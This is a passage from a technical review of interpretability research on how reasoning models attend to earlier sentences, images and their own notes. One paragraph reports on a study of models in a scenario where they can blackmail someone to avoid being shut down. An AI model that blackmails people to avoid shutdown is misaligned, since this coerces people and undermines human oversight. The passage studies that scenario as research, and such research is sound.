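Receiver heads attend most to sentences that start a calculation or state a conclusion, and Bogdan and colleagues use these peaks in attention to divide the trace into blocks. They also find links between distant sentences by suppressing attention to one sentence and measuring the effect on later ones. Suppressing sentence 12, which raises the possibility of a leading zero, strongly affects sentence 66. Suppressing sentence 32, where 419,430 first appears, affects sentences 46 and 59, where the model begins and finishes its check.

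The evidence for sentence 13 is strong, because resampling measures the outcome directly. The links between sentences are harder to interpret. Sentences 12 and 66 both mention leading zeros, so hiding sentence 12 might only make a phrase in sentence 66 less predictable. The account also simplifies the trace, in which the model goes back and forth between 19 and 20 for several more sentences after sentence 66.

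### Tests on other models

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the attention analysis with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Receiver heads again favoured plans, doubts and checks, but the differences were smaller, and the researchers used the top 64 heads instead of 16 because this made the differences clearer. Unlike in the Qwen model, receiver heads were not more common in late layers, and they did not focus more sharply than in a version without reasoning training.

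Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) later pointed out in *Thought Branches* that resampling can make an important idea look unimportant, because a model often restates a removed idea a few sentences later. They therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer came back, and measured its importance using only those continuations.

They tested this on four larger reasoning models in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The original measure gave all kinds of sentences about the same importance. Under the stricter measure, plans mattered most and statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. The correlation of 0.22 in *Thought Anchors* is therefore between attention and a flawed measure of importance, and the correlation between attention and the stricter measure could be higher or lower.

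*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested the suppression measure on four models and five sets of problems. The paper's own method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence at a time and records how much less probable each later sentence becomes. Each method was scored by deleting the sentences it ranked highest and measuring the total loss of probability, with higher scores being better. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on school mathematics, AttriCoT scored 217 and the suppression measure 182. The test favored AttriCoT because it used the same kind of deletion. The suppression measure still came fairly close in most comparisons and narrowly won one, so it also performs well outside the original 20 traces.

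A less compute-intensive variant zeroed attention weights in a single layer, estimated the effect on the output, and scored at most 111. It didn't use receiver heads, so the result isn't evidence against them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses receiver heads in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only to find influential sentences.

There is a parallel at the level of tokens. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) measures how far back a model attends at each step:

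$$D_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\bar a_{t,i}\,\min(t-i,\,W)$$

Here $\bar a_{t,i}$ is the attention weight averaged over heads that mostly attend to nearby text, and $W$ caps the distance. The resulting value peaks where a new chunk of text begins and drops inside the chunk, where each token mostly continues the one before. A few tokens also receive attention from many later positions. Both patterns resemble the sentence maps, in which a few steps organise the text between them.

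### Attention to an image fades

When a model reasons about a picture, its context contains a fixed block of image tokens and a growing amount of its own text. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked attention to both in eight models on four sets of questions. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. The largest weight any head gave the image also declined, so averaging over heads alone doesn't explain the pattern.

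Some of this decline occurs because attention weights are relative. *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that new text adds terms to the softmax sum while the number of image tokens stays the same, so the image's share of attention can shrink even if its scores don't change.

Sammani and Deligiannis therefore also deleted all image entries from the cache at a chosen step. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B:

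| Image deleted | LogicVista (logic puzzles) | HallusionBench (yes-or-no questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 51.6% | 75.7% |
| After 50 tokens | 27.9% | 74.2% |
| After 100 tokens | 35.5% | 75.5% |
| After 200 tokens | 46.0% | 75.6% |
| After 300 tokens | 47.5% | 75.6% |

Attention to the image declines on both tests, but deleting the image early severely hurts performance only on the puzzles. No one could have predicted this difference from the shape of the attention curve alone. The recovery at later steps is also overstated, because deletion can't affect answers that have already ended. On HallusionBench, for example, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers averaged only 109 tokens.

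*ReMAP* (2026) measures the decline without using attention. The researchers kept the text that a model had written, scrambled the images, and checked whether the most probable next token changed. On V\*Bench, a test of fine visual detail, it changed at 15.4% of positions early in the reasoning and 2.4% late. The text still contained anything the model had already written about the images, so this measures only their direct influence.

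In text-only problems, Wei and colleagues found that the model's direct reliance on the prompt fell at first, then rose to a peak between 50 and 80% of the way through the output. They suggest that the model returns to the question to check its answer. *Why and When Visual Token Pruning Fails?* (2026) found that attention also shifts between parts of an image during visual reasoning, so the regions that get the most attention at the start may be the wrong ones to keep.

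### Forgotten or written down

A model's fading attention to an image is sometimes interpreted as forgetting. *Remember-R1* (2026) gives an example in which a model invents a blue sphere, counts it along with the real objects and gets the wrong answer. After training meant to sustain its use of the image, the model's attention to the image still fell over time, but less than it had before the training. Alternatively, a model may stop attending to the image because it has copied what it needs into its own text.

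A counting task shows how this can happen. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed models a sequence of letters, one at a time, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. They estimated how much each position influenced the answer by fitting

$$y=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $y$ is the model's final preference for one letter over the other, and $x_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on which of the two appeared at position $i$. A perfect counter would have equal weights $w_i$.

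When seven models answered directly, the last letters influenced the answer far more than the rest, but when the models reasoned first, the weights became nearly equal. In the four models whose attention the researchers measured, the final step still attended mostly to the first and last letters. The middle letters influenced the answer through the reasoning. In selected traces, attention moved along the sequence as the model counted, and the final step attended partly to the counts the model had written. An attention map of the final step alone would not have shown most of the evidence behind the answer. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes similar behaviour when models list records from a long text, with some heads attending mainly to the next record on the list.

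Xue and colleagues didn't alter the written counts to see whether the answer changed. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Need to Keep Looking at Long Videos While They Reason?*, did this kind of test with videos. In their method, LookAway, the model Qwen3.6-27B first writes short notes on what the question requires. The system then hides the video's cache entries, and the model reasons from its notes. These are the results for questions about lectures (VideoMMMU) and short films (Video-Holmes):

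| Condition | VideoMMMU | Video-Holmes |
|---|---|---|
| Video visible throughout, no notes | 85.8% | 71.3% |
| Notes, then video hidden | 83.2% | 70.9% |
| Notes, video left visible | 84.5% | 69.8% |
| Ordinary reasoning, video hidden at the same step | 81.2% | 67.1% |
| Video hidden from the start | 69.0% | 65.3% |

Leaving the video visible after the model had written its notes did not significantly improve accuracy. When the researchers replaced the notes with those for another video, accuracy fell by 22 points on the lectures and 17 on the films, below the score with no notes. The answers therefore depended on the content of the notes. Attention to the video fell by 66% after the model wrote notes, even when the video was still visible, compared with 43% over the same steps of ordinary reasoning. In this case, attention to the video faded largely because the model had copied information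 from it into the notes.

The notes don't contain everything the model kept. When Li and colleagues gave the notes to a model that had never processed the video, it got only 81 to 87% of their benefit. Most of the rest seems to come from the question's cache entries, which the model computed after the video. When the question's tokens could not attend to the video during prefill, the model's immediate answers were no better than without a video.

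A detail survives this way only if the model wrote it down. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, constructed conversations in which an assistant mentions one fact about an image but not another. When they then hid the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B could recover the stated fact from the text. The unstated fact left no reliable trace, even though the model had processed the whole image. The same was true of Idefics3-8B.

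Low attention to a region at one moment therefore doesn't show that the model can do without it. Chen and colleagues ranked 16 regions of each image by the attention they received during the first question of a conversation, then measured how much later answers suffered when each region was hidden. The correlation between attention and this damage was −0.10 in Qwen and −0.26 in Idefics, and keeping the most attended regions worked worse than keeping random ones. In Qwen, the first region received the most attention in 152 of 200 conversations, which suggests that attention depended more on position than on content. Zhou and colleagues found that attention was much better than chance for choosing which half of an image to discard, but they tested it on the question the model was answering at the time.
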